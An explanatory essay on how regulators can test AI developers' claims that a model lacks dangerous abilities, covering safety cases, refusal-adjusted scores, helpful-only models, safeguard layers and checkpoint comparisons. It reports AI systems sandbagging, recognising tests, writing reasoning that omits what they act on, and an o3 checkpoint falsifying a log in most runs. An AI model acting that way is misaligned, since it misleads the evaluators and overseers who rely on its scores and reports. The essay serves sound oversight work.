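# Testing AI Models Without Safeguards, at Earlier Checkpoints and After Fine-Tuning: What Regulators Need to Check an Inability Claim

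## Inability arguments and the versions of a model

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do large-scale harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. When a model does badly on these tests, its developer can make an inability argument, which is the argument that release is safe because the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. Regulators may find this argument hard to judge because a model can score low for reasons other than lack of ability. The model may have refused the task, or a filter may have cut off its answer. The testers may have done too little to draw out its best work. The model may also, at least in principle, have done badly on purpose. A tester's ability to rule out these other explanations depends largely on which version of the model the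 tester can examine and what the developer lets the tester do to it.

Inability arguments are usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that checking a design against a list of rules was enough. A safety case has a scope (the conditions under which it holds), objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments and evidence. One objective in the paper's sketch for an AI system is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so it does not help the developer to say that nobody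 has seen the dangerous ability.

AI fits this tradition badly in one respect. Engineers write down what an aircraft control system should do and then check that it does so. But AI developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it, and its risks change with further training or when new software is built around it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

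*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes inability as one of four ways to argue that a model is safe, and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because this robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm says the diamond is safe (deference, which for AI means relying on the word of a credible AI adviser). An inability argument has to hold even if the developer removed every restriction and published the model for anyone to download.

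A model's refusal to help with a nerve agent supports a claim about its behaviour, and a filter that blocks the answer supports a claim about control, but neither shows whether the model knows the chemistry. A developer uses the same evidence twice if it tests the public product, reports the low score as inability, and then lists refusals and filters as additional protection.

### The premises

Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into six premises:

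1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has worked out how users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to test and which a model would have to manage in order to carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at them, that is, further training on chosen examples or rewards.
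4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at these tasks.
5. The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as people modify it or it goes on learning.
6. The red team is roughly as good at finding harmful plans as real attackers, or the model, would be.

Success at a task shows that a model has an ability, but failure isn't enough to show that it lacks one, because a better prompt might have worked or the model might have hidden what it could do. Clymer and colleagues propose addressing this with fine-tuning. Red teamers carry out the proxy task themselves, record how they did it, train the model on the recordings and test it again. If the model still fails, the developer has much better grounds for saying that it lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues rate training on demonstrations above reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts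 and so teaches the model little if it never produces one.

They acknowledge that the fourth premise may not hold. The model might be able to do the task in a way that the demonstrations do not show. The training run might go wrong, or the examples might be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. In 2024 they thought that researchers did not yet understand these assumptions well.

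The fifth premise is easy to overlook but may be the most awkward for a regulator, because a test examines the model as it is today, while the claim covers everything people will do to it later. Someone may train published weights (the numbers that make up a model) on new data. Even if the weights stay private, users keep improving the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A developer can watch for such improvements and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but only if the weights have stayed secure. Alternatively, the developer can establish a margin of safety with evidence that the model also fails much easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, and for additional training that uses more than 10% of the original pre-training compute.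 Once progress has used up the margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

Safety margins are wide when the proxy tasks are easy. Easy tasks from 2024 include scoring above 50% on questions about bioweapon development and using a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for online piecework. A model that cannot open an account is unlikely to support itself on the internet. Once models pass the easy tasks, the developer must switch to harder ones. Failure at a hard task rules out less, because an attacker may be able to get by without that particular skill.

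### From objective to test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for hacking. Four of its seven authors worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, the government testing body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), so the template gives some idea of what an official tester might look for.

At the top stands the objective, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The wording is deliberately qualitative, because the authors did not think that anyone could yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold. They then separate familiar kinds of attack from novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release and on a plan for taking the model offline. (That plan is of little use if the weights are public.)

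For familiar attacks, the developer sets out risk models, each made up of a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert looks for and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, and the developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer should cover at least the easiest risk models, because a model that cannot help with the least demanding attack probably cannot help with harder ones either.

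The template then uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests the discovery of vulnerabilities and another tests their exploitation. The pass mark is based on human performance, ideally measured by testing how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer in a hurry to release might be tempted to choose tasks that its model happens to do badly.

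Finally, the developer runs the evaluation, either with human participants who use the model or with the model working as an agent, alone or under light supervision. Under the template, a score below the apprentice mark is not enough to conclude that the model lacks the ability. The developer must also claim that the evaluation drew out the model's capabilities as fully as the risk model requires.

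Let S be the model's test score, T the score at which it would become dangerous, and G the largest plausible gap between what the model did on the test and what it could do. The developer may infer inability only if S + G < T. Most published results concern S. Testers ask for kinds of access that mainly help them estimate G.

Goemans and colleagues divide the possible sources of the gap into weak testing effort, which they call "prosaic underelicitation", and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. A novice will not build elaborate tools, so a test of what novices could do doesn't need them. If the attacker is a well-resourced state, testers should try prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning over many rounds until further work brings little improvement. Even then, the state may have something the testers lack,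 such as a private database of vulnerabilities to train the model on. The template allows for this by setting T conservatively.

For sandbagging, the main evidence is again fine-tuning on demonstrations. The paper argues that a scheming model could not keep sandbagging through this training without a sudden, large jump in capability, and that the developer can look for such jumps by tracking capability growth across a family of models. This is one reason to measure a model at more than one point in its development. The paper adds that fine-tuning can still miss a hidden ability if the demonstrations are a poor fit for the model.

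The template assumes, without offering evidence, that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important sources of under-elicitation. It does not list refusals separately. But since it defines inability as holding without any safeguards, a test on a model that refuses the tasks has to count as weak effort.

In 2024, some researchers called it very unlikely that the models of the day could sandbag. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's latest models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. This finding does not show that the models held anything back, but it weakens the case for dismissing the possibility, because a model would have to recognise tests to do badly on purpose only in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in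 August, includes sandbagging among the threats it assesses, and its limitations section includes the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

### How a model reaches release

The word "model" can refer to several different versions, and an inability claim can be well supported for one version but untested for another. The table lists these versions in a simplified sequence.

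| Stage | What the developer does | What a tester could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trains a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection | Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that the developer saves along the way |
| Instruction and reinforcement training | Uses examples and rewards to make the model follow requests and complete tasks | Later checkpoints; a helpful-only model, if the developer leaves out refusal training |
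| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | The finished weights, without filters |
| Deployment | Adds classifiers (separate models that block harmful inputs or outputs), monitoring and account controls | The product that customers use |

Checkpoint access mainly covers the versions in the first two rows. Access without safeguards can mean access to the finished weights with the classifiers switched off, or to a model that was not trained to refuse. Fine-tuning has no row because a tester with permission can start it from any of these versions.

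In practice the middle rows overlap. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, one round of training on human feedback makes the system both helpful and harmless. Anthropic (2026), in its online summaries of its models, likewise describes a single phase of post-training that makes Claude an effective assistant that behaves according to the company's stated values. A developer that trains for both at once may have no saved copy that follows instructions well and refuses nothing, in which case someone has to build one for the test.

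Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable, which is generally available, has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran its catastrophic-risk evaluations on Mythos so that the results would reflect the model's underlying capabilities. Mythos 5.1 still refused 88.5% of a set of harmful coding requests and 87.5% of a set of harmful tasks on a computer in Anthropic's tests. A regulator who is told that an evaluation ran without product safeguards therefore still does not know whether refusal training was in place.

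Testing only the public product can also mean testing the wrong model. Help Net Security reports that when the classifiers on Fable 5.2 block a request, the customer gets an answer from an older model instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). An outsider who put a set of biology questions to Fable 5.2 would be grading Opus 5 on every question that triggered the classifiers, so the average score would not accurately measure either model.

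Earlier versions can also be more capable than the final one. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

### Which inability claims remain in late 2026

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers arguably already made inability arguments in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Developers still do, but about fewer and more extreme abilities.

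Chemical and biological weapons are the clearest case. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help for people with a basic technical background who want to make known weapons. In 2025 the company stopped being confident that its models fell short of roughly this level. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model gave weapons help at the level then called ASL-3, and it released the model with the matching safeguards. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it had not quite found that the model has them. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. The company no longer claims inability here and relies on safeguards, including classifiers that screen conversations as they happen.

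Anthropic's inability claim now applies to CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and which the company concludes Opus 5.5 does not reach. Experts who probed the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not catch. A regulator would find these judgements about the quality of work harder to check than a score on a set of questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, also called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than it had been for earlier models. In November the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. No plan that participants produced with a model's help has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility so far, but graders estimated that reproducing the Mythos 5.2 submissions without the model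 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. thezvi agrees with the conclusion but asks what result would have changed it, which is a reasonable question because nobody can say how much margin remains without a stated T.

Even in this case, Anthropic relies on safeguards as well as inability. It gives Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than the CB-1 finding alone would call for, which limits the damage if the CB-2 judgement is wrong.

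In cybersecurity, the two leading American developers now make different arguments. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level, the highest in its framework, so its case for release has to rest on safeguards and restricted access. Anthropic still claims inability at its own upper tier. It says Mythos 5.2 cannot run a complete cyber operation autonomously while developing novel attacks and adapting to keep its foothold. This tier is far above the apprentice in the 2024 template. The same model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark.

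The claim about AI research shows how quickly an inability argument can expire. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could substitute for its research staff, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress. In September, Opus 5.5 looked well short of substituting for staff. It scored 55.8% on an internal test of real engineering problems, and Anthropic thinks a model that could substitute would reach 85%. In November the company again judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. thezvi disputes this, citing an estimate that progress is running at 1.88 times its earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. He is right that an interval including 2 cannot support a confident claim that the figure is below 2. He also quotes Anthropic's S-1, the US filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, in which Anthropic says it has determined that the threshold is met. The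 two statements are technically compatible, because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and the S-1 determination rests on expected progress.

Clymer and colleagues anticipated this. They rated inability arguments highly for practicality and strength, but poorly for how well they extend to more powerful systems. They reasoned that a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

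For models below the frontier, developers often support an inability claim by comparing the model with a more capable one. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons in part that the model's chemical and biological risk does not exceed that of Mythos 5. It also places Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, below CB-2 because more capable models do not meet that threshold, and it tested Haiku's weapons-related abilities only with automated tests. This approach saves much work and is usually sensible. But if testers under-elicited the stronger model, the error carries over to the assessment of every model the developer compares with it. The ranking also does not hold for every skill. On one part of a test that involves predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

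## Testing a version without refusal training or filters

If a grader gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, the test mixes up what a model will not do with what it cannot do. Suppose a model succeeds in a share q of the tasks it really attempts, and refuses a share r of all the tasks. Its measured score is then

S = (1 − r)q

If the model's true ability q is 40% and its refusal rate r is 70%, it scores 12%. With a danger threshold T of 25%, the model appears to be 13 points below the threshold when it is actually 15 points above. Refusals alone add 28 points to the gap G between the score and true ability. For a model this capable, any refusal rate above 37.5% would bring the score below the threshold.

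A tester who knows r can divide the score by 1 − r, which here gives back the 40%, but the estimate rests on fewer tasks. On a test of 200 tasks, the model would have attempted only 60, and 24 successes out of 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 52%. At a refusal rate of 98%, only four attempts would remain. The correction also assumes that the refused tasks were about as hard as the others, which is doubtful if the model refuses whatever looks most dangerous. Without that assumption, the tester knows only that the score without refusals would have been between 12% (if the model had failed everything it refused) and 82% (if it had solved all of it). That range is exactly as wide as the refusal rate, so testing a version that refuses less would narrow it.

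A test in Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows the effect on a small scale. The model gets an ordinary task plus a harmful side task, which it has to finish without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.8 succeeded in just over 1% of runs. But at the highest effort setting, it attempted the side task in only about a third of runs, compared with roughly 90% for the older Opus 4.6. Dividing by the attempt rate gives a success rate above 3%, which is still low enough to support the conclusion that the model has little ability to do this. However, the difference between the two models' raw success rates partly reflects how willing each was to attempt the side task.

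*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, for this reason separately measures a model's knowledge, its resistance to attempts to extract harmful answers, and how harmful its answers are. A high knowledge score overstates the risk if the model refuses to give harmful answers, while a high refusal rate understates it if the few answers that get through are usable. The harm score covers only the answers the model gave. The formula above works because q and r are both shares of the same set of tasks, but the three *FUSE* scores have different units, so adding them would make no sense.

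### What stays on when testers switch something off

Developers typically use several layers of safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which describes practice among the industry association's member companies. A tester may remove some layers and not others. The table is ordered from the least access to the most.

| What the tester uses | What is off | What can still lower the score |
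|---|---|---|
| The public app | Nothing | Every layer |
| The developer interface, with no system prompt | System prompt | Account limits, classifiers, refusal training |
| An account with an exemption | Also some classifiers | Remaining classifiers, refusal training |
| The finished weights with all classifiers off | Also account limits | Refusal training |
| A helpful-only model | Also most or all refusal training | Leftover refusals, skill lost in making this version |

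Account controls determine who may use the model, how much, and for what. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that usage limits on a commercial product may stop outside testers from running enough trials for a statistically meaningful result. Anthropic lets verified security professionals apply for exemptions from the blocks on Claude Opus 5, so two careful testers with different accounts could report different scores for the same model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model reaches the Critical level of cyber capability "with the right tools and access", so testing through an ordinary account would be a poor way to check that statement.

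The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, seems to matter least. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 gave a harmless response to 97.98% of harmful requests without a system prompt and to 99.17% with the consumer site's default prompt. The prompt therefore reduced the share of harmful answers from about 2% to 0.8%, while refusals of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects rose from 0.36% to 0.49%. A tester who removes only the system prompt leaves most of the protection in place, because refusal training already prevents almost all harmful answers.

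Classifiers can have a much larger effect. On Opus 5, a probe that reads the model's internal activations screens all traffic for signs of harmful hacking and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. The developer's policy partly determines what the classifiers block. By default, those on Opus 4.8 stop work on exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) but allow searches for vulnerabilities. The public product could therefore seem fairly good at finding flaws but very poor at exploiting them, more because of the developer's rules than the model's skill.

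Turning off every classifier doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training, and these remained in Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's tests without added safeguards, Opus 5 refused 89% of malicious coding requests but helped with 99.82% of legitimate or dual-use ones. How far refusals distort a capability test therefore depends a lot on how malicious the tasks appear. Refusals may barely lower the score on a hacking exercise that resembles ordinary security work, but they may reduce it to zero on a test that asks the model to run a disinformation campaign.

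Developers may also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and even a helpful-only model usually keeps the effects of this filtering. Filtering limits the model's capability, and a low score should reflect that. But the Forum warns that users can get around it by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt or through fine-tuning. An inability argument that relies on filtering has to cover those users.

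### Why someone has to build the helpful-only model

Developers often train for several aims at once, so a tester cannot always get the model as it was just before refusal training. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "pre-mitigation model" for any version that refuses nothing, even if the developer made it specifically for the test.

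Testing an earlier checkpoint does not necessarily help, because even one from pretraining, when the model is still learning from its large collection of text, may carry some safety training if developers started it early. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models given safety measures earlier in pretraining complied more often with harmless requests, which gives developers a reason to start early.

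Broadly, a developer can build a helpful-only model by rerunning the later training with harmlessness training reduced or left out, or by training an existing model to stop refusing. Anthropic's May card says its helpful-only variants had their safeguards "trained away", but its introduction describes a version without any safeguards that exists during training. In July, Anthropic described safeguards as "removed" in the biology tests and referred to "reduced harmlessness training" in a test of influence campaigns. These may all be the same procedure, but a regulator shouldn't have to guess, because a model with reduced harmlessness training may still refuse some requests.

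Vague labels have misled readers. Meta reported cyber tests of its Llama models "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues found that those versions still refused requests. Bowen and colleagues also criticise Anthropic's older term "low-refusal", which came with no figure for how often the model refused. They say a pre-mitigation model should, at minimum, comply with every request it can help with. A developer can show this by publishing r for the helpful-only model on the same tasks as the capability score.

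### Is it a fair stand-in?

A helpful-only model that refuses nothing may still be less capable than the model the developer releases. It may come from an earlier snapshot that missed the last weeks of training, or the training that removed its refusals may have damaged other skills. Either problem would make its scores artificially low, just as refusals can for the released model.

Bowen and colleagues offer some evidence on the damage. They trained five Llama models to stop refusing and compared them with the originals. Refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from between 69% and 99% to between 0% and 6%. Accuracy on WMDP-Chem, a set of multiple-choice questions about chemistry relevant to weapons, changed by at most two points, as did scores on a common-sense test.

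This is encouraging, but the evidence comes mainly from three models. The medium-sized model slipped from 54% to 52% on the chemistry questions, and the two large ones stayed at 64% and 66%. The two smallest scored between 22% and 29%, about what guessing gives with four options, so they had little skill to lose.

The results on free-form questions are harder to interpret. The medium-sized model's refusals fell from 80% to 8%, and by the formula its score should have risen sharply, but it fell from 18% to 15%. Only one of the five models improved. The training may have harmed their ability to write out an answer, but there were just 39 questions, so each one is worth more than two and a half percentage points. The grading was also faulty. One original model was credited with 18% correct answers while refusing 84% of the questions, although it could have answered at most 16% correctly. The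 paper treats the multiple-choice results as more reliable, which is reasonable. But those results measure recall, and a model could keep its recall and still get worse at a task that takes hours.

A better check is to give the helpful-only model and the released model the same harmless tasks and see whether the helpful-only one does at least as well. The paper's definition already requires similar or greater capability in areas where neither version refuses. The tasks should be close to the dangerous ones. General tests, such as the trivia and school mathematics in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, can reveal broad damage, but a regulator worried about viruses would want tests of ordinary laboratory planning and the analysis of harmless proteins. If the dangerous task involves tools and many steps, the harmless one should too, with the same time limit.

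The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real deficit from chance. If both versions score around 80% on 500 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a three-point deficit could easily be chance. The developer should state beforehand how large a deficit it would accept, and add any deficit it finds to G.

For its automated biology tests on Opus 5, Anthropic runs several snapshots and a helpful-only model, then reports the highest score on each test. This protects against relying on one weak version, and it is cautious because the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate ability. But if refusals lower the scores of all the ordinary snapshots and some other defect lowers the helpful-only model's score, the real ceiling would be above every score. Reporting only the highest score also leaves out how the versions compare, which a regulator would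 want to see. The published score on one long virology task was 0.802, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, but readers can't tell from it which version achieved it.

### Publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues want developers to report results with and without safeguards, to show both whether a model has a dangerous ability and how reliably it refuses to use it. If a model lacks the ability and refuses reliably, it is probably safe to release, even with open weights. If it lacks the ability but refuses unreliably, it may be safe today, but the developer needs better safeguards before the next model. If a model has the ability but refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it through a controlled service, as long as nobody steals the weights. If a model has the ability and refuses unreliably, the developer should not release it in any form until the safeguards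 improve.

One study measured ability and compliance separately in four models from 2024. Versions without safeguards weren't available, so the study estimated ability from the WMDP-Chem benchmark, whose questions are mild enough that the released models almost never refused them. It then tested compliance with 39 more openly dangerous chemistry requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on ability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three models with 10–15%. If 60% accuracy counts as dangerous, o1 and GPT-4o are both above the threshold but need different responses. OpenAI should concentrate on protecting the weights of o1, which complied with few of the requests, and on fixing GPT-4o's refusals.

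Raising or lowering the threshold changes the verdicts heavily, and at 80% all four models are acceptable. The threshold was chosen for illustration, and the study states that its numbers are not definitive. Knowing the answers to chemistry questions is also some way short of being able to make a weapon. The study does show that low-refusal questions can stand in for a missing helpful-only model when the subject is factual knowledge. It is harder to see an equivalent for a long hacking task, where the dangerous part is the work itself.

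Only the score without safeguards counts for checking an inability claim. The score with safeguards is still useful because the difference between the two shows how much the release depends on safeguards. Someone could object that a safety case needs only one good argument, so a developer can prove inability or show that refusals are reliable without doing both. The paper rightly responds that the results should also guide preparation for stronger models and for safeguard failures.

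In the authors' survey, few developers gave both. OpenAI did for o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place, Anthropic reported only low-refusal versions, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of its V3 model at all. In 2026 Anthropic did publish paired cyber results, in its card for Opus 4.8:

| Test and measure | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known vulnerabilities reproduced at the first try | Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% |
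| CyberGym: the same | Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| Firefox: full working exploit | Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Firefox: at least partial control | Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 0% |
| Firefox: at least partial control | Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: flaw that lets an attacker write outside the permitted memory | Opus 4.8 | 18.1% | 4.9% |

On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks, the safeguards eliminated almost 99% of Opus 4.8's successes and about 90% of Opus 4.7's. Someone who tested only the public products would conclude that Opus 4.7 was seven times as good as Opus 4.8 at reproducing vulnerabilities, when it is slightly worse. The safeguards also hide the large difference between the models in the Firefox results, because both score zero with safeguards on.

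"Off" in this table refers to the classifiers. Anthropic uses the finished model unless it states otherwise, so the 78.8% probably comes from a model that still had its refusal training. The figure is best read as a minimum, though such a high score suggests that refusals lowered it only slightly.

Refusals interfered much more with Anthropic's test of influence campaigns. The test asks a model to run a simulated social media operation for several weeks, either to discourage a candidate's voters or to inflame divisions within a country. The finished version of Opus 5 refused, so its ability could not be measured. The helpful-only version reached median scores of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32, compared with 21.0 and 24.0 for the helpful-only Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign. Outsiders can use the scores to question that judgement.

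### Reading transcripts instead

A regulator without a helpful-only model could ask for the transcripts of a test and separate refusals from failures, but this takes judgement. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals on safety grounds from statements that the model cannot carry out the action, and finds that one answer can contain both. The study counts refusals without a stated reason, which are common in the Llama family, as refusals, but does not count answers that only claim inability. Another team could classify these answers differently and get a different r from the same transcripts. Incomplete answers are even harder to classify, because the transcript may not show whether the model withheld the crucial step or could not produce it.

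Charnock and colleagues argue that access to reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers, helps testers tell refusals and apparent underperformance from a true limit. This depends on the trace matching what the model does. In sabotage tests by AISI, whose findings Anthropic reproduces, the discrepancy rate between reasoning and output was 1.6% for Opus 5 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also describes an expense-checking task in which Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might count a receipt twice and would mention this. The final report did not mention it. At the same point in the reasoning, a tool that translates the model's internal activations into words produced "maybe the grader is lenient". If the translation is accurate, the written reasoning left out the possibility of a lenient grader.

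Developers already audit transcripts on a fairly large scale. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model look for refusals and sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled 780 transcripts, and a grading model marked five as suspicious. A researcher read those five and found no clear sandbagging. If the grading model missed nothing, zero cases in 780 would put the true rate below about 0.4%. But the grader was another Anthropic model, and nobody has shown how often it misses a quiet refusal. Of the 780 transcripts, 500 came from a helpful-only version. Anthropic had found that refusals lowered the ordinary model's scores on some of its biology tests, and it changed the version it tested instead of correcting the scores afterwards.

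That was the right choice, because even perfect sorting measures only r. When a model refuses a task, the transcript contains no attempt, so it can't show whether the model would have succeeded. A regulator can use transcripts to reject a score that refusals have lowered, but needs to test a version that attempts the tasks to find out what the score would have been without refusals.

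## Testing intermediate training checkpoints

Developers save checkpoints partly so that they can go back if something goes wrong in training, and testers can run each one like any other model. With several checkpoints, a tester can check whether an ability grew smoothly or jumped, and find when in training a score fell or the model began to recognise tests or do badly on purpose. They can also check whether the copy they tested matches the released model.

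### Smooth growth and sudden jumps

Goemans and colleagues want developers to track capability growth because they think a model could keep sandbagging through fine-tuning only after a sudden jump in capability. If fine-tuning worked on a developer's earlier models and the new model scores about where the trend predicted, there is no sign of such a jump, so the new model probably can't resist fine-tuning either. If it still fails the task after fine-tuning, it probably lacks the ability.

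A smooth trend is therefore only indirect evidence. It gives a reason to trust fine-tuning, but a model can also reach a dangerous level smoothly. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the scores come from the models under suspicion, and a model could stay on the trend line by underperforming on purpose. Goemans and colleagues suggest tracking pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts the next piece of text) as well as test scores. Loss is presumably harder to fake, but a normal loss is weak evidence about a specific skill such as exploiting software flaws.

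Checkpoints from a single training run provide many more data points than a family of models of different sizes, and they share a design and most of their training data. But developers change the training method partway through, and an ability can then rise steeply for ordinary reasons. *Where It Breaks* (2026) gives a small example, in which an AI agent learns to play Pac-Man. The starting checkpoint cleared the final stage in none of 96 attempts. The agent cleared it 57 times after 249 training updates and 78 times after 335. Between those two later checkpoints, clears of an easier stage also rose from 83 to 96, even though training no longer included that stage. A tester therefore shouldn't skip a dangerous task just because the latest round of training was about something else.

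Pass-or-fail scores can also make smooth growth look like a jump. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model completes each with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then

P = p³²

At p = 90% the model completes about 3% of its attempts, at 95% about 19%, and at 99% about 72%. Real attacks are less simple because a model can retry a step or find a way around it. Still, a tester who wants to know whether growth was smooth should count completed steps as well as completed attacks.

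### Predicting later copies from earlier ones

If early checkpoints reliably predicted later ones, a regulator could anticipate a dangerous ability. Comparing the training stages of OLMo 3 allows a rough check of whether they do, because its developer, AI2, publishes checkpoints from throughout training. After pretraining, OLMo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns from example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with rewards that can be checked automatically (RLVR).

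*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured two of a model's skills after SFT, after DPO and after each of two rounds of RLVR. The model scored 0.44, 0.39, 0.53 and 0.61 at telling coherent descriptions of a research method from incoherent ones, and 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06 at spotting fabricated statistics. The paper says the first skill improved at every stage, but the score for that skill fell after DPO.

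A straight line through the first two scores would predict 0.29 for the final copy on the first skill, less than half of what it reached. For fabricated statistics, the same method predicts 0.02, close to the actual 0.06. The large error on the first skill is unlikely to be due to chance, because each stage had about 7,680 trials. Two points are too few for a good forecast, but more SFT checkpoints would not necessarily have helped, because the steepest gains came under a different kind of training. Forecasts from earlier copies are probably safest within one stage, and a developer should test again whenever the training method changes.

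### Finding where a score fell

Suppose a model solves 35% of a set of dangerous tasks at one checkpoint and 15% at release. Later training may have taught it to refuse or hold back, leaving the ability intact, or may have damaged the ability itself. Until the developer shows that the ability is gone, a cautious regulator would add the 20 percentage points to G, the gap between the test score and what the model could do.

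The stage at which the score fell helps distinguish these explanations. If it fell during refusal training and scores on similar harmless tasks held steady, the developer has probably suppressed the behaviour and left the ability in place. If those scores fell too, damage is more likely. Fine-tuning the later copy on a few examples is another check, since a skill that returns very quickly was probably not lost.

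Anthropic did some of this checkpoint testing for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the passage quoted by thezvi, it searched for refusals and sandbagging in transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, as well as from the final and helpful-only ones. Its researchers then manually reviewed cases where scores had dropped a lot between earlier and later checkpoints. This is a sensible use of limited time, because hidden ability would be most likely to show where there is a large drop.

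Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour disappeared, but may not show why. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI compared the released version of its o3 model with a checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning. In one test, which gave the model a strong push towards a goal and a reason to falsify a log, the checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and the released model in 0.7%. The rate of reasoning about oversight or grading also fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write such reasoning down.

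### When models begin to recognise tests

The o3 comparison comes from a study that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published with OpenAI in September 2025. The released o3 occasionally remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and these remarks affected how often it misbehaved. To find out where the remarks came from, the researchers ran alignment tests on checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and took place before any safety training. The rate of such remarks in the model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training, although the training included no alignment tests.

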